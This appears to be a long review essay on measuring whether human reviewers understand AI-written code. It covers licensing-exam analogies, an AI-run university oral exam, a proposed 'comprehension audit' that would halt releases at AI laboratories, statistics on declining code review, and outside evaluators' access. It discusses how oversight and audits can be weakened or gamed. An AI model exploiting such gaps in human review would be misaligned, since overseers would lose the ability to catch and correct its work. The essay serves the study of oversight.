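An online shop could make a similar catalogue for the reviewers of its payment code. The shop would mark what the code does when the bank doesn't answer as important, but not the wording of log messages. The NRC also tells writers of practical tests to avoid any item if getting it wrong couldn't help justify refusing a licence. That is a good rule for code quizzes. It would exclude a question about how many return statements `charge_once` has, because no company would stop someone from approving payment code for miscounting them.

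The practical parts would transfer too. A reviewer could get a working copy of the shop and a pull request that introduces a double charge, with comments from colleagues who had missed it. To pass, the reviewer might have to identify the double charge and block the merge. Approving the change without comment would count as agreeing with it, as it does for reactor crews.

The preparation would be much harder to copy. Planning for a reactor exam starts about 240 days ahead, and the NRC estimates that a plant that prepares its own exam spends an average of 2,250 hours on the paperwork. Plants may also "freeze" their procedures for training and exams, using one fixed version even if the real procedures change. But some candidates have failed the written exam after answering from a newer version they had seen in the control room.

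Programmers may change a codebase many times a day, and an exam about `charge_once` would be out of date as soon as somebody fixed the double charge. A company could therefore use a long, carefully prepared exam to test lasting knowledge, such as how payments fail and how the shop's main systems work together. Passing it would not show that a reviewer understood a new pull request. To test that, the company would need a short exam written the same day, which nobody would have time to check as thoroughly as a reactor exam.

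The NRC's ban on phones may not suit reviewers either. In the practical parts of its exam, candidates may consult the procedures and diagrams that operators normally have, though they must know some things by heart. Reviewers normally have AI tools, so an exam that bans them measures how people work without their usual tools. Such an exam is still useful for finding out whether a reviewer could notice the tools' mistakes.

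### Allowing AI and testing understanding separately

Examiners can avoid policing how people write code by letting them use AI and then testing whether they understand the result. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a trial of this approach in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where 247 students sat 546 exams on three assignments.

Students took the exam in a room with recording equipment but no supervisor. An AI examiner asked each student three questions about specific lines of their own code and adjusted the difficulty based on the answers. Students had 16 minutes to type their answers, or 19 if entitled to extra time, and the clock stopped while the examiner was writing a question. Staff had removed topics if students could answer questions about them from the assignment instructions alone. A second AI model graded the code without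 seeing the exam. A third graded the conversation without direct access to the code, and its score made up 75% of the grade.

Students' scores for explaining their code in the conversation correlated moderately with their average grades across their degree (0.42), but not detectably with scores for the quality of the same code (−0.07). The lack of correlation with code quality is what one would expect if AI had helped write much of the code.

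The link with degree grades is weaker evidence that the exam measures understanding, because students who write clearly under time pressure tend to do well in most courses. Sarne and colleagues have not compared the exam grades with those of human examiners. The third model was given only the code quoted in the conversation and the AI examiner's marks, so a fluent but false explanation could get a high grade if the examiner missed the error.

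The models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average. Sarne and colleagues contrast this with a course of 628 students in which staff spent about 180 hours giving each student two five-minute oral exams. That is about 17 minutes of staff time per student.

This design makes accusations about the code itself unnecessary. The system estimates whether the student wrote the code, but staff receive that estimate only as advice, and it doesn't affect the grade. Students can still cheat in the exam, and a student in an unattended room could hide a phone as easily as the students at Twente. Students can also ask an AI system for likely questions the night before and memorise the answers, as people might for an oral audit.

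## Oral comprehension audits at AI laboratories

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral examination called a comprehension audit. The people responsible for a piece of AI research or engineering would explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to halt every release that depends on the work until they could. The proposed audit has no results yet.

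Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, which suggests they might need such a test. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. A mistake in this kind of work can also end up in a trained model, where it may be undetectable, and fixing it means training the model again.

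### Someone must know each part

An audit covers one contribution, a unit of work that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs. Examples are a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the laboratory trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits (individual saved changes) across many pull requests, or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

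Bodkin and colleagues require the team as a whole to understand its work, because AI research is too collaborative for one person to know everything. One member may know the data and another the code that scores the results. For each important aspect of the work, at least one member must be able to answer the auditors' questions. A pass is therefore little evidence that any particular reviewer understood the code. A team can pass even if one member approved a pull request without reading it, as long as a colleague understood the change.

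The required depth depends on the subject. The table gives an invented question for each of the three tiers. All three questions are about a program that trains many versions of a model and picks the best one.

| Tier | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process behind it | What happens to a training run that stops early? |
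| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Which settings scored best, and by how much? |
| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour | Why did those settings make the model more accurate? |

A team can answer "nobody knows" to the third question and still pass, because nobody fully understands how large neural networks work and every team would otherwise fail. Contributors only have to know as much about that as the rest of the industry does. "Nobody knows" is not an acceptable answer about the ordinary software around the model, even if an AI system wrote it.

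### From secret preparation to a halted release

The auditors work inside the laboratory for months. They learn its systems, follow its releases and experiments, and choose contributions to audit, some at random and some because of warning signs. They then study the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the team. They may use AI to prepare, but they must understand the work well enough to lead the conversation themselves.

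The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting. The notice should be too short for the team to learn what it doesn't already know, though Bodkin and colleagues don't say how much notice to give. The team's organisation proposes who will attend, and the auditors compare the names with the project's history and can require others to attend.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors ask open questions, restate the answers in their own words to check their understanding, and follow up on anything that sounds weak. Auditors should make allowances for nerves, disabilities and people who aren't speaking their first language.

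The auditors then grade five areas: architecture and design, implementation, process, key findings, and analysis of results. One critical gap fails the whole contribution. If the gap is in a less important component or was left by a colleague who recently quit, the auditors can give a conditional pass with a deadline for closing it. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining team two months to relearn what a departed expert knew.

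The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. It can then appeal to an audit review board. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second one. Restrictions stay in force during an appeal.

After a failure, the laboratory must pause releases of any system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. This covers more than rules that apply only to public releases. After repeated failures, the responsible unit can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. The laboratory's managers enforce these rules, and the auditors only check that they do.

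### The run that never finished

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional audit of an experiment harness, a program that trains a model with many different settings and tests each version. The harness combines the test results into one score and automatically passes the best version to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of its code. The auditors chose the harness because the team was merging three times as much code as before with fewer review comments per line, even though a person reviewed every pull request and the automated tests passed.

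The team leader describes the whole harness correctly. When asked why it uses one combined score, he gives the sensible reason that separate pass marks for each test had held up too many experiments. The auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader says the harness would leave it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague opens it and finds that the harness keeps the run and fills in each missing result with the median of the completed runs.

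A simplified version might look like this:

```python
def score(run, completed):
    total = 0
    for test in ["accuracy", "regression", "safety"]:
        result = run.get(test)
        if result is None:
            result = median(r[test] for r in completed)
        total += result
    return total / 3
```

Here is what it would do with four invented runs. Run D stopped before its last two tests, so the figures in brackets are medians.

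| Run | Accuracy | Regression | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.90 | (0.90) | (0.90) | 0.90 |

In the fictional audit, if run D wins, the harness sends other teams a model that has not been safety-tested. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened. The team passes on architecture but fails on implementation, so it fails overall.

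The leader's wrong answer describes what most programmers would expect a harness to do, so someone could give it from general knowledge, just as a reader can guess from the name `charge_once` that the function never charges twice. Asking to see the line exposed the gap, which the general questions had missed because the answers to them were true. An auditor can ask to see the line without knowing the answer in advance. The colleague who found the line read it correctly on the spot, but this doesn't change the team's result, because the audit is about what they knew when they started using the harness.

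The AI model Claude Fable drafted this case, and Bodkin and colleagues edited it. The case explains how an audit should work, but it isn't evidence that real audits would find such gaps. Real contributors may be less cooperative than the colleague who opens the file and reads out the damaging line, and a real auditor might not think to ask about runs that stop early.

A second fictional case, also drafted by Claude Fable, shows how hard the grading could be. An engineer ran a set of tests twice because one result in the first run had swung by six points. The second run looked normal, so the engineer reported that one without finding the cause of the swing. The auditor asks what justified leaving out the first run. The engineer believes it was an outlier but can't defend the choice. The team passes, because Bodkin and colleagues treat this as an error of scientific judgement and not a lack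 of understanding. They want to fail only teams that can't explain what they did, so that people have no reason to hide mistakes.

That aim is sensible, but another auditor could reasonably have failed this team. Under the marking scheme, contributors should be able to reason about the limits of their analysis when someone raises them, and the engineer couldn't. If the results simply vary a lot from run to run, choosing the run that looks normal makes the model seem more consistent than it is.

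### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small share of a laboratory's work, so they need to know what a sample can reveal. Suppose a share *f* of all contributions would fail. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *P* of seeing at least one failure is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

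Rearranging gives (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1 − *P*. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the number of audits needed, rounded up:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit and the auditors want a 90% chance of catching at least one, they need 22 audits (ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) = 21.9, rounded up). The other sample sizes that Bodkin and colleagues list follow the same formula.

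| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of audits a laboratory needs hardly depends on its size. Twenty-two audits work about as well for 50,000 contributions as for 500, so sampling is attractive when AI systems produce more code than anyone can read.

The laboratory's 22 passes without a failure are weak evidence that its failure rate is low. The highest failure rate *f* compatible with that record at the 95% level satisfies (1 − *f*)²² = 0.05, which gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/22), or about 13%. More than one contribution in eight could therefore fail despite the perfect record. Lowering this limit to 1% would require 299 passes in a row, which would take nearly three years at two audits a week.

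The calculation assumes that the audits are independent, which is reasonable if the auditors draw each contribution at random from the whole laboratory. If they save time by auditing two contributions from each of 11 teams, and each team either understands both or neither, they have in effect done 11 audits. Their chance of seeing a failure drops from 90% to 69%.

The calculation also assumes perfect grading. If the auditors fail only half of the teams that deserve it, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the chance of catching at least one such team in 22 audits falls to 68%. After 22 passes, the true rate could then be as high as about 25%. If the auditors also wrongly fail 2% of teams that do understand their work, they have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in 22 audits, and each wrong failure may halt a release unnecessarily.

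Random audits are suited to detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is Bodkin and colleagues' main concern, but they would probably miss a single disastrous gap. To find one, auditors have to follow warning signs, but the failure rate among contributions they already suspected doesn't show how common failures are among the rest. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want the two kinds of audit reported separately. They let auditors drop a contribution chosen for its warning signs if, after preparing, they think it looks well understood or harmless, but not one drawn at random.

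### Fewer comments on each line

A decline in human review is one possible warning sign. Bodkin and colleagues looked for it in open-source AI projects belonging to 224 organisations, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each of four quarters. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Between the two periods, regular contributors increased their code submissions by a median of 183%.

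The table leaves out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Its last two rows can be calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 changed lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Changed lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
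| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, which Bodkin and colleagues take to suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. The drop is partly due to longer pull requests. For pull requests without detected AI use, comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. By June 2026, reviewers commented just as often on a pull request with detected AI use as on one without. The drop per line still matters if every line needs attention, but the line count includes automatically generated files that nobody would normally read.

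The gap in review rates between the last two columns is also fragile. Weighting projects by their number of regular contributors instead of pull requests eliminates it, so a few busy projects may be responsible.

Human review fell most steeply among the 42 accounts with very high output, from about half of their pull requests in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. But among projects active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so much of the fall comes from changes in which projects the study covers. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI.

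None of these figures measures understanding. Reviewers may discuss a change in a call, or leave small corrections to an AI reviewer and spend their time on the design. AI use is detectable only when a tool leaves a trace, so the group without detected AI use also contains some generated code. The laboratories' private code may also be very different from the code studied. Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors can use such numbers only to decide where to look. In their fictional case, every pull request had a review and the team still didn't understand its harness.

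They suggest other signs a laboratory could collect from logs of its staff's sessions with AI agents, such as how often people question what an agent did or open its output. They have not tested any of these. Comparing them with grades from real audits would show which are useful.

### Cramming for an audit

A team with a day to prepare for an audit could ask a coding agent to explain the team's harness, list likely questions and help rehearse the answers. The team might well find the rule about medians that way. It could also try to have an AI system supply answers during the meeting.

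Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team won't know the agenda and will have little time to prepare. Auditors can also depart from the agenda, and memorised answers tend to fail after one or two follow-up questions. The auditors compare what people say with records from the time of the work, such as design documents and notes on decisions. Contributors also have less reason to cheat because a failure isn't supposed to harm anyone's career.

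Cramming before an audit makes the sample unrepresentative. The auditors examine 22 contributions to learn about the thousands they don't examine. If people study their work only after learning of an audit, the 22 will pass and the auditors will learn nothing about the others. Cramming does have some benefit, since a team that studies its harness on Tuesday understands it on Wednesday and may fix the fault.

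How well the reply works depends largely on the length of the notice, which the proposal doesn't specify. Several busy people have to attend, which pushes the meeting later. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the auditors record that they were unable to assess the contribution, and the laboratory must treat it as if it had failed until the meeting happens. A team that expected to fail could therefore delay the meeting, accept the pause, study, and then pass with no failure on its record. The review board could close this loophole by treating unexplained delays as failures.

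Strict rules against cramming can also hurt honest people. Someone who understood the code in March may have forgotten much of it by May and would need an hour of rereading to explain it. Auditors can give credit for good records from March, but many programmers keep few records, and an AI agent can produce plenty of them for a team that understood nothing. Auditors may also fail a team on suspicion of cheating alone, and they could mistake a nervous pause for reading an answer off a screen.

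### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Auditors may go easy on a laboratory that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues reply that governments could require audits by outsiders whom the laboratory doesn't choose, and that a separate body could certify the auditors and check their work. These remedies would help, but they mostly don't exist yet. Until they do, the proposal would rely on evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI choose to invite.

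OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts are concerned about the evaluators' independence because the companies choose them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a clearer conflict, which is that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine.

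An independent auditor who lacks knowledge or access can still do a superficial job. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors who are experts in the subject and spend a long time inside the laboratory. METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows how much access they might get. Reuters reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it keeps the architecture of its models off limits, so auditors with the same access couldn't properly question a team about a change to that architecture.

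OpenAI's terms for outside assessors would make oral audits harder. In November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

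An auditor who needs the company's permission to talk to the person who accepted an agent's work can't require that person to attend. The auditor may also be unable to publish the findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would restrict what a comprehension audit could publish, because its main evidence is what employees say. A failed audit could still halt a release under these terms, since that requires only an internal report, but the public might never learn why.

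### Blame and competition

Engineers could become scapegoats for a laboratory that gives them more generated code than anyone could read. Bodkin and colleagues take this objection from the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They reply that the team shares responsibility, that nobody has to explain what the whole industry doesn't understand, and that a laboratory may not discipline anyone for failing an audit or count the failure against them in a performance review. They also say that an executive has to take charge of the remedy.

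In a team of five, though, everyone will know who couldn't answer, and managers receive the report. A ban on retaliation can prevent a dismissal more easily than it can prevent a manager from quietly thinking less of someone. The proposal also relies on some personal pressure. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and were less prone to automation bias, and they expect audits to have a similar effect on research staff. Staff who were sure an audit couldn't affect them might not check any more carefully than before.

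Competition threatens the scheme, because a laboratory that halts a release may fall behind one that doesn't. Bodkin and colleagues reply that independent auditors and public reports would make it harder to weaken the audits quietly, and that laboratory leaders have their own reasons to fear losing track of what their systems do. They also saw the September promises as a sign that laboratories were competing to be safer.

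Later events further support the objection. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Boise State Public Radio reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, said on X that the company was quietly retreating from its promise of "employee-like access". Those disputes were about access and publication, but a comprehension audit would also let outsiders trigger a halt, which is a far larger concession for a laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the best protection would be a legal requirement for all competing laboratories.

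### A three-month pilot

Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a pilot at one laboratory, in which a failure wouldn't stop anything. Two outside auditors would spend about two weeks learning the laboratory's systems and then carry out two audits a week, at least 22 in total. The whole pilot would take about three months.

The auditors would need about 1,000 hours in total, or 45 hours per audit. The laboratory would need about 150 hours, not counting the work of training the auditors and giving them access. Meetings would take 132 of those 150 hours, with four people attending each of 22 meetings for an hour and a half. This is very little time for a large company. But two weeks of training seems short for auditors who must recognise a wrong answer about any part of the laboratory's work.

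The pilot would succeed if it met these targets:

- The two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings of the five areas.
- They agree at least 90% of the time on whether an area has any minor gaps.
- They finish preparing within the time allowed in 90% of audits.
- At least 90% of meetings take place within the agreed period.

The pilot would also record how often the auditors found minor gaps, whether the proposed warning signs predicted them, and what the participants thought of the process.

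The first target is easier to reach than it looks. Suppose each of two auditors passes 95% of areas and fails the other 5% at random, regardless of the answers. They would both pass 90.25% of areas and both fail 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% of their ratings. A measure that allows for chance agreement, like the one Arvan and colleagues used for students' summaries, would show that these auditors had no common standard.

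Bodkin and colleagues also admit that the pilot couldn't explain a lack of gaps. The staff might understand their work very well, or the audits might be bad at finding ignorance. A laboratory could help tell these explanations apart by adding a few audits with known answers. For example, without telling the auditors, it could have volunteers spend an afternoon with an AI-written summary of a contribution they had no part in, then present that contribution. If the volunteers passed, the other passes would be weak evidence of understanding.

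By late November 2026, no laboratory appeared to have run such a pilot. The assessments OpenAI announced that month cover its models, training and monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but none tests what OpenAI's staff understand. The staff time required is unlikely to be the reason. Mowshowitz writes that Apollo's assessment alone will put six people inside OpenAI for four months, while the pilot would need two auditors for three months.

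## What the tests have in common, and what they establish about oversight

A comprehension audit would take about 45 hours of the auditors' time, while a person can search a short method for planted changes in about four minutes. But the audit covers far more code and is harder to cheat on. The table compares these and the other tests.

| Test | What examiners observe | Code it concerns | Time | Scoring | Main confound | Ease of cheating |
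|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz after programming | Answers about a library | Snippets in the quiz | 25 minutes for 14 questions | Marking scheme | Memory and prior knowledge | Easy without screen recording |
| Timed reading test | Multiple-choice answers | Code on the screen | 5 to 9 minutes per piece | Answer key | Reading speed | Easy if unsupervised |
| Planted changes | Marks on suspicious lines | Self-written, generated or unseen methods | 2 to 4 minutes per method | Known positions | Memory of the original | Easy with a copy of the original |
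| Correctness judgements | Accepting, rejecting or predicting output | Short generated functions or checks | Short per item, but needs many items | Answer key | Readiness to accept | Easy for anyone who can run the code |
| Explanations and questions about a change | An account of how the code works | The person's own change and the code around it | About 10 minutes for eight questions | People or AI models grade | Fluency | Easy in writing, harder in conversation |
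| Licensing exam | Written answers and supervised tasks | None yet; would suit lasting knowledge of a system | Six hours for the written part alone | Answer key and examiners | Nerves and outdated questions | Hard |
| Comprehension audit | A team's answers to follow-up questions | A whole contribution | A 90-minute meeting plus preparation | Auditors grade five areas | Study after the notice | Hard in the meeting, but teams can cram |

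Most of the quick tests are easy to cheat on, because supervision and follow-up questions take time. Every test in the table can cover the specific change a reviewer has to approve, except the library quiz and the licensing exam, which cover general knowledge.

### Where the experiments agree and disagree

Several experiments found that working code is poor evidence of understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, in *Beyond the Prompt*, and in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people got code working with an assistant but then showed gaps in their understanding.

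People's confidence was not much better as evidence of understanding. Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study were about equally sure of correct and incorrect assertions, and participants in Oertel and colleagues' study mostly rated their own understanding highly.

The experiments' results seem to conflict on whether AI assistance harms understanding. People scored lower after using AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial, in Bergh and colleagues' experiment and in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They scored about the same in White and colleagues' experiment, and higher in Contractor and Reyes's.

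Much of this disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. Shen and Tamkin, like Bergh and colleagues, tested what people had learned or remembered, while White and colleagues left the code on the screen, so students could catch up on anything they had missed. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, using an agent clearly harmed recall but not predictions about the effect of a change. Contractor and Reyes's students were trying to learn rather than to finish a program.

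Reviewers can normally see the code, so they may lose less understanding by using AI than the quiz results suggest. But White and colleagues' questions were too easy to show whether this is true, and students in *(Im)Paired Programming* who had used the agent did worse on questions about the purpose of a snippet they could see. *Faster but Not Wiser* was too small for its results to count against the other findings.

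### From a score to a caught fault

A good score shows that someone can oversee AI-written code only if it reflects understanding of that code, and if that understanding helps them find both accidental and deliberately hidden faults. The person also needs time to look for faults and the authority to stop the change.

There is reasonable evidence that scores can reflect understanding of particular code if the questions are about that code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, for example, students' scores on questions about their own websites helped predict how well they later extended those sites. But extending a website is a different job from reviewing it. As *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) puts it, whether someone's understanding is adequate depends on the person, the thing they understand and the purpose.

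Fully understanding code includes knowing its faults. A reviewer who fully understands the payment function `charge_once`, for example, knows that it can charge a shopper twice. Oertel and colleagues measured comprehension by having people find faults, so their scores can't show that comprehension leads to fault-finding. To test that, researchers would have to measure understanding with questions about something else, such as when the function contacts the bank, and check whether people who answer well also notice the double charge.

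None of the experiments behind the table did this for code review. The nearest evidence is the link in Oertel and colleagues' study between participants' self-ratings and how quickly they found changes, but the ratings measure how well people thought they understood. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded both understanding and the quality of AI-assisted work. In the seven sessions that ended with the person understanding the result, the work averaged 62% for validity and only 23% for completeness. Seven sessions are too few to show whether understanding improved the work, and the researchers measured understanding as short-term recall. The results do raise the possibility that people who make the effort to understand get less done.

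A direct test would not be hard to design. Each reviewer could judge 20 changes, half of them sound and half containing real mistakes by AI systems. After each decision, the reviewer would answer a few questions about parts of the change unrelated to any mistake. Asking them earlier could prompt a closer look. Researchers could then compare each reviewer's decisions on the changes they understood well with their decisions on those they understood badly.

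That comparison would control for differences in ability between reviewers, but some changes are both easier to understand and easier to check. The researchers could therefore let each reviewer discuss a randomly chosen half of the changes with someone who knows the code. If reviewers understood these changes better and caught more of their faults, better understanding would be a likely reason, though the conversation might also have drawn their attention to the faults.

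It also matters how many more faults reviewers would catch if they understood more of the changes. Suppose reviewers understand 80% of changes, and catch half the faults in those but only a tenth in the rest. If faults are equally common in both groups, reviewers catch 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% of all faults. Understanding every change would raise this only to 50%. The table shows how the results change when the numbers in this invented example are varied.

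| Situation | Changes understood | Faults caught in those | Faults caught in the rest | All faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Full understanding | 100% | 50% | – | 50% |
| Same understanding, better searching | 80% | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| Less time for each change | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |

Given these numbers, a company would gain more by teaching reviewers to search better than by making sure they understood everything. For instance, it could give them a checklist that includes working out what happens after a timeout.

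The conclusion depends on where the faults are. If the 20% of changes that reviewers don't understand contain half of all the faults, reviewers initially catch 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% of faults, and full understanding raises that by 20 percentage points instead of 8. This case seems more realistic, since complicated changes are probably both harder to understand and more likely to contain faults. However, reviewers might catch fewer than half of the faults in complicated changes even when they understand them.

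Deliberately hidden faults are probably harder to find than accidental ones, and none of these experiments measured how much understanding the code helps reviewers find the hidden ones.

Even a reviewer who could understand a change may not have enough time to do so. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, claimed that a developer using AI took six days to rewrite a large piece of software in another programming language (Fortune, 2026). He estimated that a human team would have needed about a year. A reviewer keeping pace would have had six days to read what might otherwise have been a year's work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

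In the invented example, suppose coding agents double the number of changes, and reviewers with no extra time understand only 40% of them. The share of faults they catch falls to 26%. The number of faults doubles from 100 to 200, and the number that gets through rises from 58 to 148. A quiz taken in a quiet room would not measure these changes.

Small decisions can be rushed too. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that ask a person to approve a command when the person cannot realistically assess its consequences in the time available. If a rule requires only approval or rejection, a person can satisfy it without understanding anything about what they are reviewing.

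These experiments provide even less evidence about authority, because none tested whether reviewers would block a change that a manager wanted to release. If a company overruled a quarter of justified objections, the 42% in the example would fall to 31.5%.

### Understanding as a precondition

Bodkin and colleagues think that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. They point to a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They don't think a company would satisfy the statement by collecting signatures for every such step from people who had no idea what they were signing.

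They also distinguish between code that is too difficult for experts to understand and code that is too long for them to get through, and expect the amount to overwhelm reviewers long before the difficulty does. If they are right, comprehension tests are useful now, because someone with enough time could still understand almost any single change.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The paper also argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output, and so have to supervise the work as it happens.

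Mitchell and colleagues mostly blame the design of the tools and the work. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and the agent generates its reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and help people keep track of what an agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and protect their skills. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a company that finds low comprehension scores should look at its tools and workloads before blaming its reviewers.

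The most explicit standard comes from Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. They define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding that a person in a given role needs for their oversight to mean anything. It consists of three capacities, and strength in one can't make up for a lack of another:

- **Verification** means being able to find the flaw in plausible output, such as noticing that `charge_once` does not live up to its name after a timeout.
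- **Reconstruction** means being able to work out under time pressure what happened and why. A shopper complains of two charges, and the reviewer works out that the bank's first reply got lost.
- **Boundary awareness** means recognising when to stop and ask, for instance by finding out from the bank what a timeout means before approving the code.

Lin and colleagues want programmers to be checked regularly without AI help, but don't expect them to memorise syntax or do everything by hand. For software engineers, they suggest diagnosing planted bugs, tracing the causes of past incidents and explaining the conditions that must always hold in a program. If a company can't keep someone above the threshold, it should redesign the work, narrow that person's role or give the responsibility to someone else, rather than keep holding the person accountable for something they can't control.

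They also claim that oversight often collapses at the threshold instead of declining gradually. Understanding may seem unnecessary for months while the AI system works well, until an unusual failure shows that it is missing. This is plausible, but their position paper presents no measurements of such a threshold. Oertel and colleagues' averages fall fairly steadily from self-written to generated to unseen code, but this isn't strong evidence against a threshold, because the average could decline smoothly even if each of the 35 participants had a sudden drop at a different point.

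### Approving the plan instead of reading the code

Cherny describes AI adoption as a series of steps in which people gradually stop reading code. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, by step 3 the safeguards are automatic reviews and control over what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and people "steer by intent" while hundreds or thousands of agents run. Cherny says Anthropic is at step 3 and moving towards step 4.

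Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to the software development life cycle (SDLC) for companies that use its products, explains how this can work. People first approve a written statement of what they want, then a specification, and then a plan that lists the files to change, the risks and the tests that will show the change works. Engineers revise the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could carry it out. AI systems do most of the code review, and people review only regulated and critical code. Anthropic argues that reading every line made sense when people wrote the code, but that people can't read code as fast as agents write it.

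Anthropic sells the agents, so it has an interest in removing this bottleneck. But people without that interest make similar arguments. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that developers must be able to verify changes confidently, but thinks reading every line has never been the most effective way to verify them.

A specification can do better than a reader. Suppose the specification for `charge_once` requires that a shopper never pay twice for an order, even if the bank takes the money and its reply gets lost. An agent could turn this into a test with a simulated bank, and the original function would fail the test without anybody reading the code. But somebody first has to think of the lost reply, and a product manager who hadn't would approve a specification that the faulty function meets.

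This approach therefore still depends on people understanding the problem, and companies could test that in much the same way. Before approving a plan, the approver might have to say what should happen if the bank doesn't respond. But the answer wouldn't show whether the finished code follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Under the playbook, AI reviewers compare the code with the plan, which should help unless they make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code.

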